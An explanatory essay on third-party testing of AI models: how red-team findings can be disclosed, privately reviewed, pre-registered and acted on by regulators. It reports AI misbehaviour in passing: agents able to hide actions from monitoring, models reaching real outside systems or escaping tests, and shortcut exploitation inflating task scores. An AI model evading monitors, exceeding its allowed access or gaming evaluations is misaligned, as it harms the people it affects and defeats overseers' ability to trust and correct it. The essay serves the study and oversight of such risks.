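A company has good reason to withhold the questions in a biology test, because they are hazardous material. But the hazard is a poor reason to withhold its reasoning, since the company can state what score it would have considered dangerous, and why, without revealing any questions.

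Another is that no single score decides the matter. Staff weigh many results together with expert opinion, and a published threshold would make the process look more mechanical than it is. That is probably how these decisions are made. But it means the published scores are only part of the grounds for the conclusion, and readers should treat the rest as the opinion of a company that wants to sell the model.

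A better reply is that companies have since changed what they claim. Those that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 claimed only that they couldn't rule out the danger. That requires much less evidence than a claim of safety, and high scores support it well. The companies must then show that the safeguards work, and the evidence for that comes largely from jailbreak tests whose details they have good reason to keep secret.

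Stein-Perlman could make his criticisms only because the three companies had published their scores. A developer that publishes nothing gives critics no weak arguments to criticize, so anyone who judges companies by the visible gaps in their reports will trust that developer more than it deserves.

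## How can a finding be checked without publishing the method?

A consumer watchdog that gets a broadband company's chatbot to reveal a stranger's address could announce only that it did so, publish the exact messages that worked, or disclose something in between. GAO took the middle option when it described its procedure but withheld its prompts.

| What the watchdog publishes | What a reader can then check | What an attacker gains |
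|---|---|---|
| The claim | Almost nothing, so the reader has to trust the watchdog | Knowledge that there is a leak to look for |
| Test conditions, such as the version, safeguards and time allowed | Whether the test resembles real use | A rough idea of the effort needed |
| The scoring rule | Whether each "success" is really a harm | Very little |
| Aggregate data | Whether the numbers support the conclusion | A hint about which weakness to try first |
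| Transcripts | Whether the scoring was right, and who supplied the harmful details | Usually the attack itself |
| The working attack | Whether the result repeats | A ready-made attack, until somebody repairs the leak |

Most of the danger is in the last two rows, but the test conditions and the scoring rule can completely change what a result means. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes an example from METR, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. Publishing which successes METR excluded would not help a criminal.

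The budget matters as much. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in one set of hacking tests from 10 million tokens (small chunks of text) to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A low score on a small budget is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do, so readers need to know the budget to interpret the score.

OpenAI wants outside evaluators to report the claim they tested, the kind of tasks, the exact system, the budget, how they drew out the system's best performance and how they checked for errors. It allows exceptions for security and confidentiality concerns but doesn't specify who decides when they apply.

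### A hacking test with a mistake in it

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest cyber range. The institute's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that experts build to measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. This one, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. The institute spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

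GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs rule out a true success rate below 78% with 95% confidence, but only under the test's conditions.

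The institute disclosed a lot about those conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

- The institute had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to alarms.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
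- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login credentials, but they started further inside the network than the institute had intended.

The result supports only the claim that a model which already has a foothold in a small, well-protected network can take it over while nobody is watching. Without the admission that the models started with a foothold, a reader would naturally conclude that they could break in from outside. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is probably still valid, provided Sol also started with a foothold. In the next version, the institute plans to test models starting outside the network separately from models starting with a foothold inside it.

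Other limits may have made the models look weaker than they are. Help Net Security reports that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results, and the institute thinks the models can probably do more than it has shared.

None of these disclosures would help anyone break into a real network. The median cost of a run, $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, might encourage an attacker, but a company deciding how much to spend on defence needs that figure too. Readers still have to take the institute's word for the 23 successes, though they have somewhat more reason to because it volunteered a mistake that made its headline result less impressive.

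### What three model reports left out

Developers can also follow STREAM, a checklist proposed in 2025 for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. The items to report include the threat model, the number and type of questions, the marking method, the safeguards in force, the number of runs and the scores of human experts. None of this requires a company to publish hazardous content. STREAM's first version does not cover red teaming or uplift studies, so it would not have applied to GAO's test.

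In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. McCaslin had also led STREAM, so the team was partly judging companies by its own idea of good practice. But two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object.

Of 23 criteria, 16 had each been met at least partly by someone, which suggests that they are practical. No company came close to meeting 16 on a single test. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 that applied to one test of o3 and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19.

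Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave a margin of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Someone who read all three reports would have seen both, but not for the same model.

The missing details mattered. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had faced a harder format, so that comparison flatters the model.)

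OpenAI had tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an easier format of the virology test, with one right answer per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran both models on a harder format that asks for every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have seen no sign of this substantial improvement. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended format when the report came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for the choice, but it could have warned readers that the format might hide a difference.

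No company met the other seven criteria, one of which is providing an example question. Anthropic had a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and a reader can't tell from its description whether the model had to recall facts or plan something. One question with the dangerous part blacked out would have shown which, and OpenAI has published a partly blacked-out example before.

STREAM is a voluntary checklist, and a company could satisfy all of it with false numbers. It makes a report easier to criticise, but somebody still has to check whether the report is true.

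### A reviewer who reads the hidden part

When a company had withheld a detail as too sensitive, Reed and colleagues counted it as reported if an outside party had vouched for it. Suppose the watchdog would announce a leak in 1% of cases where none exists, and an independent reviewer who read the transcripts would miss that mistake 10% of the time. The announcement alone would multiply the odds of a real leak by up to 100. The reviewer's confirmation would raise that to as much as 1,000, even though readers never see the transcripts.

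METR has done this kind of private review for Anthropic since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied both the redacted and the unredacted draft. In May 2026, after seeing non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models automating research.

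A review from October 2026 is the best example of what the public can miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, assessed the danger from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer doesn't want. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models did misbehave. It concluded that the risk as of July was low.

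In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

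The internal version included examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever the reason for the redactions, they had made the company look safer, at least on this point. Someone with only the public version could have seen that material was missing but could not have known whether it was favorable to Anthropic.

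The reviewers disclosed two serious weaknesses in the arrangement. They worked only from the internal report, so they could judge whether the hidden passages supported the conclusion but couldn't check those passages against Anthropic's records. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments. Veto power should lower a reader's trust in a favourable review much more than in a critical one, because a company has little reason to allow unfair criticism.

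METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

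Redaction still made the findings harder to check. For a companion report, METR spent about 11 weeks on an assessment that drew on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. The public therefore had to rely on METR for much of the analysis behind the headline figure.

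A reviewer can say in one sentence whether any redacted information was important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, opens with a statement that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Every report with redactions could include a similar statement without helping an attacker.

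Preparing material for a reviewer can expose problems before the reviewer reads it. In July 2026, Anthropic had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had got into real outside systems, and it found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

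### Telling the developer first

A private reviewer can confirm a flaw but usually can't fix it. Coordinated disclosure allows time for a fix by delaying publication until the flaw is repaired or a deadline passes. METR and Redwood roughly followed this order after their summer exercise at OpenAI. The Straits Times reports that they found, among other things, an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The public learned of it only in October.

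Unlike those two groups, which had a contract and people to call, a stranger who finds a flaw often has only an email address and may not know what to write. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a standard form, which they developed with 32 other specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy. The form has fields for the system, the times, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates, along with tags that help the developer decide what to fix first. If the flaw is a bad reply, the finder should also report how often it appears.

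Reporting how often a failure occurs would settle many arguments. "The chatbot gave me an address" could describe one reply in two or one in 10,000, and the developer needs to know which before it can tell whether a repair has worked.

Anthropic was in effect asking for such a form when it asked GAO for enough detail to reproduce GAO's results. But jailbreaks often work on several models, and a form sent to one company doesn't reach the others whose products have the same flaw. Longpre and Appel therefore also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to every affected developer, including companies that build someone else's model into their own products.

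A centre that stored hundreds of unrepaired jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves, and it would have to decide which companies to trust with them. Those problems look manageable, since software security has dealt with similar ones. The form and the centre are still proposals. Some AI companies pay for reports of flaws, but Longpre and Appel found that they often accept only security flaws, so a tester who saw a chatbot give dangerous medical advice might have nowhere to report it.

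### Sealing the plan before the test

Coordinated disclosure doesn't stop a tester from changing the criteria after seeing the results. The watchdog might have planned to count only full addresses, got none, and then decided that a street name was enough. If it registers its plan in a dated public record before testing, anyone can compare the plan with the report.

STREAM similarly asks developers to give the conditions that would falsify their conclusion and to state whether they registered those conditions in advance. None of the three companies had set out such conditions concretely.

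Registering a red-team test openly would warn the company that it was coming and perhaps reveal the attack. The watchdog can avoid this with a cryptographic fingerprint. It runs its document through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the document gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document or write a second document that produces the same string. The watchdog publishes the string on the day of the test. When it releases the document months later, readers can run the formula and check whether the strings match.

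The watchdog should add a long random number to the document before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, somebody who suspects that the watchdog used one of 1,000 known jailbreaks could fingerprint all 1,000 and look for a match.

A matching fingerprint proves that the document existed on that date and hasn't changed since, but not that the attack worked. A dishonest tester could also seal 20 different predictions and open only the one that came true, unless a registry shows how many seals each tester has made.

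A single fingerprint can also cover a large set of transcripts. The tester fingerprints each transcript, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. To reveal one transcript out of 1,024, the tester releases it with ten fingerprints, which a checker can use to confirm that it belonged to the original set. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to check a model's calculations by revealing random parts of the record.

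The same method would suit a private reviewer who has too many transcripts to read. If a tester had falsified 5% of them, a reviewer who opened 59 at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false transcript, though she would still have to recognise it as false. The tester can't swap transcripts after learning which ones she wants, so the check works much like the surprise re-checks in Gujarat. The tools are old and free, but AI testers have no established practice of using them this way.

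### Proving which model answered

All of this assumes that the tester knows which model she tested. A company could give her a cautious version and sell customers a more obliging one, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that developers have a commercial incentive to do this. An evaluator wants to know exactly which model is answering, but the developer may prefer to keep that vague. The developer, in turn, may want to see the test questions, which the evaluator keeps secret because they lose their value if they end up in training data. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

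This problem already keeps evaluators from using some of their tests. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, ran OpenAI's o3 only on their semi-private questions, because anything they sent to the model passed through OpenAI's servers.

One proposed solution is secure hardware. The developer loads its model into a sealed part of a chip, the evaluator loads her questions, and the chip releases only the score and a signed statement of which programs ran. Neither side sees what the other loaded, though both have to trust the chip's maker. This would suit a benchmark much better than red teaming, where the tester has to read each reply before she writes the next message.

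Another option is a mathematical proof. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic released on 2 November 2026. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the check fails if a different model wrote the reply.

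In February 2026, the best such proofs were still thousands of times slower than running the model normally, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). Anthropic's FlashProve prototype takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing as an ordinary run. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). With that much extra computing, a developer couldn't prove every reply it sells, but it could prove a few hundred from a safety test and a random sample of those it sends to customers.

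The prototype isn't ready even for that. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which is less than many single documents. It also covers a special version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and never picks words at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 ordinarily generated replies with this version's first choices, and none matched at every word. A proof would therefore provide little evidence about the model customers normally get. Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

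Less demanding checks give less certainty. MATS, a research training programme, lists a method that compares compact summaries of a model's internal calculations. From two tokens of output, it can detect almost perfectly that someone has compressed the model to save money, a common way of serving a slightly different version from the one advertised. Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* thought current methods could prove which version is running.

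FlashProve hides the model's weights but not the prompt, so checking a proof that a withheld jailbreak worked requires seeing the jailbreak. A private reviewer could do that, but the public couldn't. The proof also covers only the model, so it wouldn't show whether the company's filters were switched on.

### One leak from start to finish

Suppose the watchdog discovers in February, using its own staff's accounts, that questions about engineers' visits can make the chatbot reveal an address. It recruits 50 customers who agree to let it try to extract their addresses. Its plan allows one conversation per volunteer and 20 messages per conversation, with the filter on. An attempt succeeds if the chatbot reveals a street name with a house number. On 1 March the watchdog seals the plan and the attack in separate documents and publishes a fingerprint of each.

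The chatbot reveals 12 addresses. The watchdog fills in a flaw report and sends it to the broadband company and to the supplier of the underlying model, which also serves a gas company and two banks. It gives them all a 90-day deadline.

The broadband company reproduces the leak the next morning and closes it within two weeks. The watchdog then tries the attack on 50 new volunteers and finds no leaks, which rules out leak rates above about 6% for that attack. At 100 attempts a month, there could still be six leaks a month, so the watchdog's testers also spend a day trying to get around the repair, without success.

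Meanwhile, a university security lab reads all 100 transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. It rejects one of the 12 successes because the reply gave a street name without a house number. That leaves 11 in 50, or 22%, with a 95% range of 12% to 36%. The lab publishes a short statement saying that it read everything, changed one score, and saw nothing in the withheld material that weakens the conclusion.

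At the end of May the watchdog publishes the claim, the conditions, the scoring rule, the corrected counts and the lab's statement. It also opens the sealed plan, so readers can confirm that the house-number rule and the 20-message limit were set before the results were known. It keeps the attack sealed because one of the banks hasn't finished its repair.

The lab compared the transcripts with the company's version number and server logs, which were more useful than a proof of which model answered would have been. Such a proof would have added little, even if the technology were ready, because the leak depended on the chatbot's access to customer records and on a filter that missed it, both of which are outside the model.

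The bank finishes in September and the watchdog releases the attack. A journalist runs it through the hash function and gets the string from 1 March. Before the release, customers could not judge whether a jealous former partner would think to ask about the engineer.

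## Do regulators and companies act on what testers find?

Most outsiders who test AI models cannot make a company fix the failures they report. Like the watchdog in the bank example, they can only set a deadline and threaten to publish. What happens after they report a failure depends on the law and on the company's goodwill.

### What the rules require in December 2026

| Rule | Must outsiders test the model? | Who sees the results? | What follows a bad result? |
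|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The company must bring the risk down to a level it has defined as acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | No | The public, in summary | Whatever the company's own safety framework promises |
| California's auditing laws | No | Mainly the auditor's client | The auditor must propose remedies |
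| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Much as under SB 53 | Much as under SB 53 |
| White House accord | The companies promise to use an outsider | Up to the company | Nothing enforceable |

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and a 2025 code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that follow the code must use outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has been through the full process, or they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

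Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The code lets companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. It also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means. A company and an evaluator could easily disagree about whether four days with a model is appropriate.

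California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A developer that releases a new model of the most capable kind must publish a report covering the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

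The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, from which they may redact trade secrets and security details. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so what the law requires after a bad test result depends on what the company promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every company policy it studied set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promised stronger safeguards once a model approached them. The state can enforce promises like these, but a company could word them so loosely that violations would be hard to establish.

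New York's RAISE Act is similar. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### California's auditors

In September 2026 California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may audit compliance with the state's AI rules. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate as experts in assessing AI risk.

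The rules for auditors are fairly strict. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), an auditor may not check its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the client within the past 12 months. Every audit report must list remedies for the faults it describes. The state can investigate an auditor that breaks the rules, strike it off and refer it to the Attorney General, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405*. But neither law penalises a developer for ignoring an audit.

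Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California, so a company may still assess itself. The CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, went further than the laws do.

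Under California's SB 813, an AI company that hires a verification organisation can choose which one and pay it directly, at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. This is uncomfortably close to the old system in Gujarat, where auditors failed to report 65% of the violations they should have reported, even though they could lose their certificates. California could avoid this by re-checking a random sample of audits, but the bill doesn't require it to.

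A lawsuit may give developers a stronger reason to act on a bad audit. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI model, the company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. On Mondaq's reading, an audit may therefore offer some protection. It could also hurt the company, since the injured person's lawyer would presumably ask what the auditor found and why the company hadn't fixed it. No court has ruled on this yet.

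The public will learn little from the new system as it stands. Verification organisations must report their methods and funding to the state and the legislature every year, but not their findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the full findings should go to both the company and the body that oversees the verifiers, so that this body also knows what the company was supposed to correct. Under this proposal, the public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations.

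*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a weaker arrangement, in which evaluators announce that a review took place but publish none of its findings. This would protect company secrets and give a little reassurance, but outsiders could not judge whether there were any problems or whether the developer had dealt with them.

California may go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises an expert group's recommendations, which Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt the proposals.

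Newsom had commissioned the recommendations in September. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites, among other reasons, apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked together to defeat companies' security. Random Lengths News reports that some of the incidents behind California's plans began inside tests, when models escaped and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. One order is weak evidence, but it suggests that politicians respond faster to incidents than to evaluators' reports.

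### Bills and promises in Washington

Members of Congress have put forward three large proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block a dangerous model. A bad test result could then stop a release, which no American law now provides for.

The bills differ in how much a developer would have to do before releasing a model. The MONITOR Act would require approval for advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

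For now, there is the accord that President Trump unveiled in late September, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. NPR reports that the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company that hired an evaluator and ignored its findings would at most be breaking its pledge, not a law.

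### 154 findings without a public response

Companies may do more than the law demands. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of this.

The team collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about the most capable models. The team classified 211 of them as adverse, meaning that a test showed something about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard. It based its definition of a hazard on the developers' own published safety frameworks, which makes it harder for a company to reply that the problem was never serious.

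Of these findings, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. The team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them (86%).

The team's definition of a response is demanding. The company must have made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It must also have documented the change in public and explicitly linked it to the finding. OpenAI's repair of the hijacking flaw that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent is the kind of response that should count, because OpenAI described the problem and credited CAISI. Google's answer to GAO, that it continues to improve its models, would not count. (GAO's report came out too late for the study in any case.)

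Suppose the broadband company fixes the leak that the watchdog found, but its release notes mention only "privacy improvements". Under this definition, the company has not responded, even though its customers are safer.

### How much does silence show?

The 86% is easy to misread as the share of serious findings that companies ignored. The remaining 25 findings, or 14%, had a public response, and that share depends on two things:

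share with a public response = share repaired × share of repairs that the company publicly links to the finding

The study's figures fit two possibilities equally well. Companies may have repaired every problem and given public credit for one repair in seven, or they may have repaired 28% of the problems and given public credit for half of those repairs.

A company's silence about a finding is weak evidence that the fault remains if companies rarely credit their repairs publicly. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company has repaired a fault or left it alone, and then hears nothing. If companies publicly credit only 30% of their repairs, silence follows 70% of repairs and every failure to repair, so the chance that the fault is still there rises only from 50% to 59%. If companies credited 90% of their repairs, the same silence would raise it to 91%.

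Companies have several reasons to repair a fault quietly. They retrain their models often, and one round of training may remove hundreds of failures without anyone listing them. By the time an academic paper appears, the company may have replaced the model. A public admission could also help someone suing the company. These reasons probably apply less to faults found by government institutes that work closely with a developer, since the developer can advertise the cooperation. The true rate of repair may therefore differ a lot between kinds of tester.

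*Unmitigated?* (2026) used public documents to examine how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, and concluded that this had probably led it to underestimate what they do. It also warned that a company may acknowledge a risk without having done anything effective about it.

The evidence that companies responded to 25 of the findings comes from the companies themselves. A company can announce a repair that doesn't work, and outsiders often can't check. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. The study also had to leave out anything evaluators told companies privately and never published.

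Casper favors stronger outside scrutiny, and he also co-wrote two papers that argue for it, Charnock and colleagues' paper on access and Brundage and colleagues' plan for auditing. But the Belfer team's main conclusion is careful, and the numbers support it. The team concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outsiders' findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. The numbers don't show how many of the 154 faults remain. Finding out would require repeating the original tests on the companies' current models.

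The team also looked at governments and documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings. Only one case involved binding action. That is a poor record, but for most of the study period few governments had any AI law to act under. SB 53 took effect eight months before the period ended, and the Commission's power to fine developers began in the final month. A similar count in 2028 would be a better test of whether officials use the powers they have.

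### A GAO report goes to the Senate

The GAO report on four chatbots shows that a finding can have political effects without being binding. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, requested the audit as the senior minority member of the Joint Economic Committee. She will become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee in January and has announced that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk.

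Hassan said that if Congress did nothing, it was "a question of when – not if" somebody would use AI to carry out a major attack. GAO had said only that misuse was a growing risk. Four successful attempts by trained investigators can't establish that an attack is inevitable, though Hassan may turn out to be right.

The hearing could still be useful, because a Senate committee can demand answers that GAO's readers can't. Senators could ask each company what it changed after the tests, when it made the change, and whether anyone outside the company has confirmed that the change works. The committee could also examine the conversations in private and settle OpenAI's question about where the details in the plans came from. But the committee can't use a hearing to order a company to repair anything, and Hassan also wants legislation.

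### Who has to prove what?

Some campaigners against superintelligence object to letting companies release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. They argue that this puts the burden of proof on outsiders, when a company that might be risking many lives should have to show that its model is safe. In their view, evaluators also make the industry look supervised when nobody can stop it, and draw talented people away from campaigning for laws that could stop it.

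Acting on what testers find matters most when the tests are weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches half of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. If outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous to block its sale, 95 models go on sale, including five dangerous ones. If developers have to show that the chance of danger is below 1%, none go on sale, because a model that passes the test still has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. The stricter rule therefore keeps five more dangerous models off the market, along with all 90 safe ones. The safe models could be sold under that rule only if the test caught at least 91% of dangerous models.

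People on both sides could accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because they value the five and the 90 differently. For chatbots that leak addresses, many people would probably accept the five. The campaigners are thinking about human extinction and would give up the 90 without much regret.

Defenders of evaluation reply that countries such as the United States and Britain generally let people sell a product until lawmakers restrict it. Somebody therefore has to persuade lawmakers to act, and test results are one of the better ways to do so. They add that a law requiring proof of safety would need people who know how to test models, and would be easier to pass if those people already existed.

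American drug law developed in this piecemeal way. Since 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, companies have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. Since 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, they have also had to prove that it works. The precedent helps the defenders' case, but it is not very comforting, since both rules came after disasters. The 211 adverse findings have led to only one binding action, so there is still little evidence that evaluations lead to regulation.

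As a middle course, regulators could require a developer to state the assumptions behind its case for safety, and halt development if it could not justify them. METR judged in its October review that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but that the company's report was inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. That review could be enough to stop Anthropic under such a rule, but not under one that required outsiders to show danger.

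### Duties to answer in medicine and aviation

Brundage and colleagues say AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The Belfer team made a similar comparison with bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies act more consistently.

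American drug regulation has a set procedure for acting on safety problems found after a drug is on sale. A manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect has 15 days to report it to the Food and Drug Administration. If the agency thinks new evidence justifies a warning on the label, the company has 30 days to propose one or explain in writing why it isn't needed. The agency can then order the change.

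The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation crashes but can't order anyone to act on its findings. It sends recommendations to others, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft. When a recommendation goes to government transport officials, the government has 90 days to state in writing whether it will carry it out in full, in part or not at all, and must give reasons for any refusal. The public can read the reply. If the FAA finds that a type of aircraft is unsafe, it can issue a directive, and nobody may fly that type of aircraft without complying.

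The aviation procedure would suit AI evaluators, who also lack the power to give orders. The workload looks manageable, because the 179 significant findings in the Belfer study average about four a month across the whole industry. A duty to reply would probably attract more reports, including bad ones, so somebody would have to screen them. The deadline would also have to be shorter than 90 days, because a company may have replaced the model by then. OpenAI needed no more than one business day to repair the hijacking flaw that CAISI found.

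If AI developers had to reply to every significant finding, a missing reply would breach the rules, and readers would no longer have to guess whether the company had fixed the fault quietly or done nothing. A company could satisfy this duty by writing that it disagrees. Aviation regulators do that too, but the investigators can then answer them in public.

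## Does adversarial testing raise public trust?

OpenAI claims that red teaming enhances public trust. Evidence for this has to come from how ordinary people react. Pollsters have often asked about testing in general, and psychologists have run experiments with safety labels, but very little of this work involves red teaming itself.

### What people say in surveys

The largest survey is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The researchers questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Respondents read eight statements, each beginning "I would be more willing to trust an AI system" and ending with a different condition. Across the eight, 83% agreed.

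Of the eight conditions, the right to keep one's data out of the system came first, at 86%. Monitoring of accuracy and reliability got 84%, and "It is assured by an independent third party" came last, at 74%. None of the eight mentioned adversarial testing.

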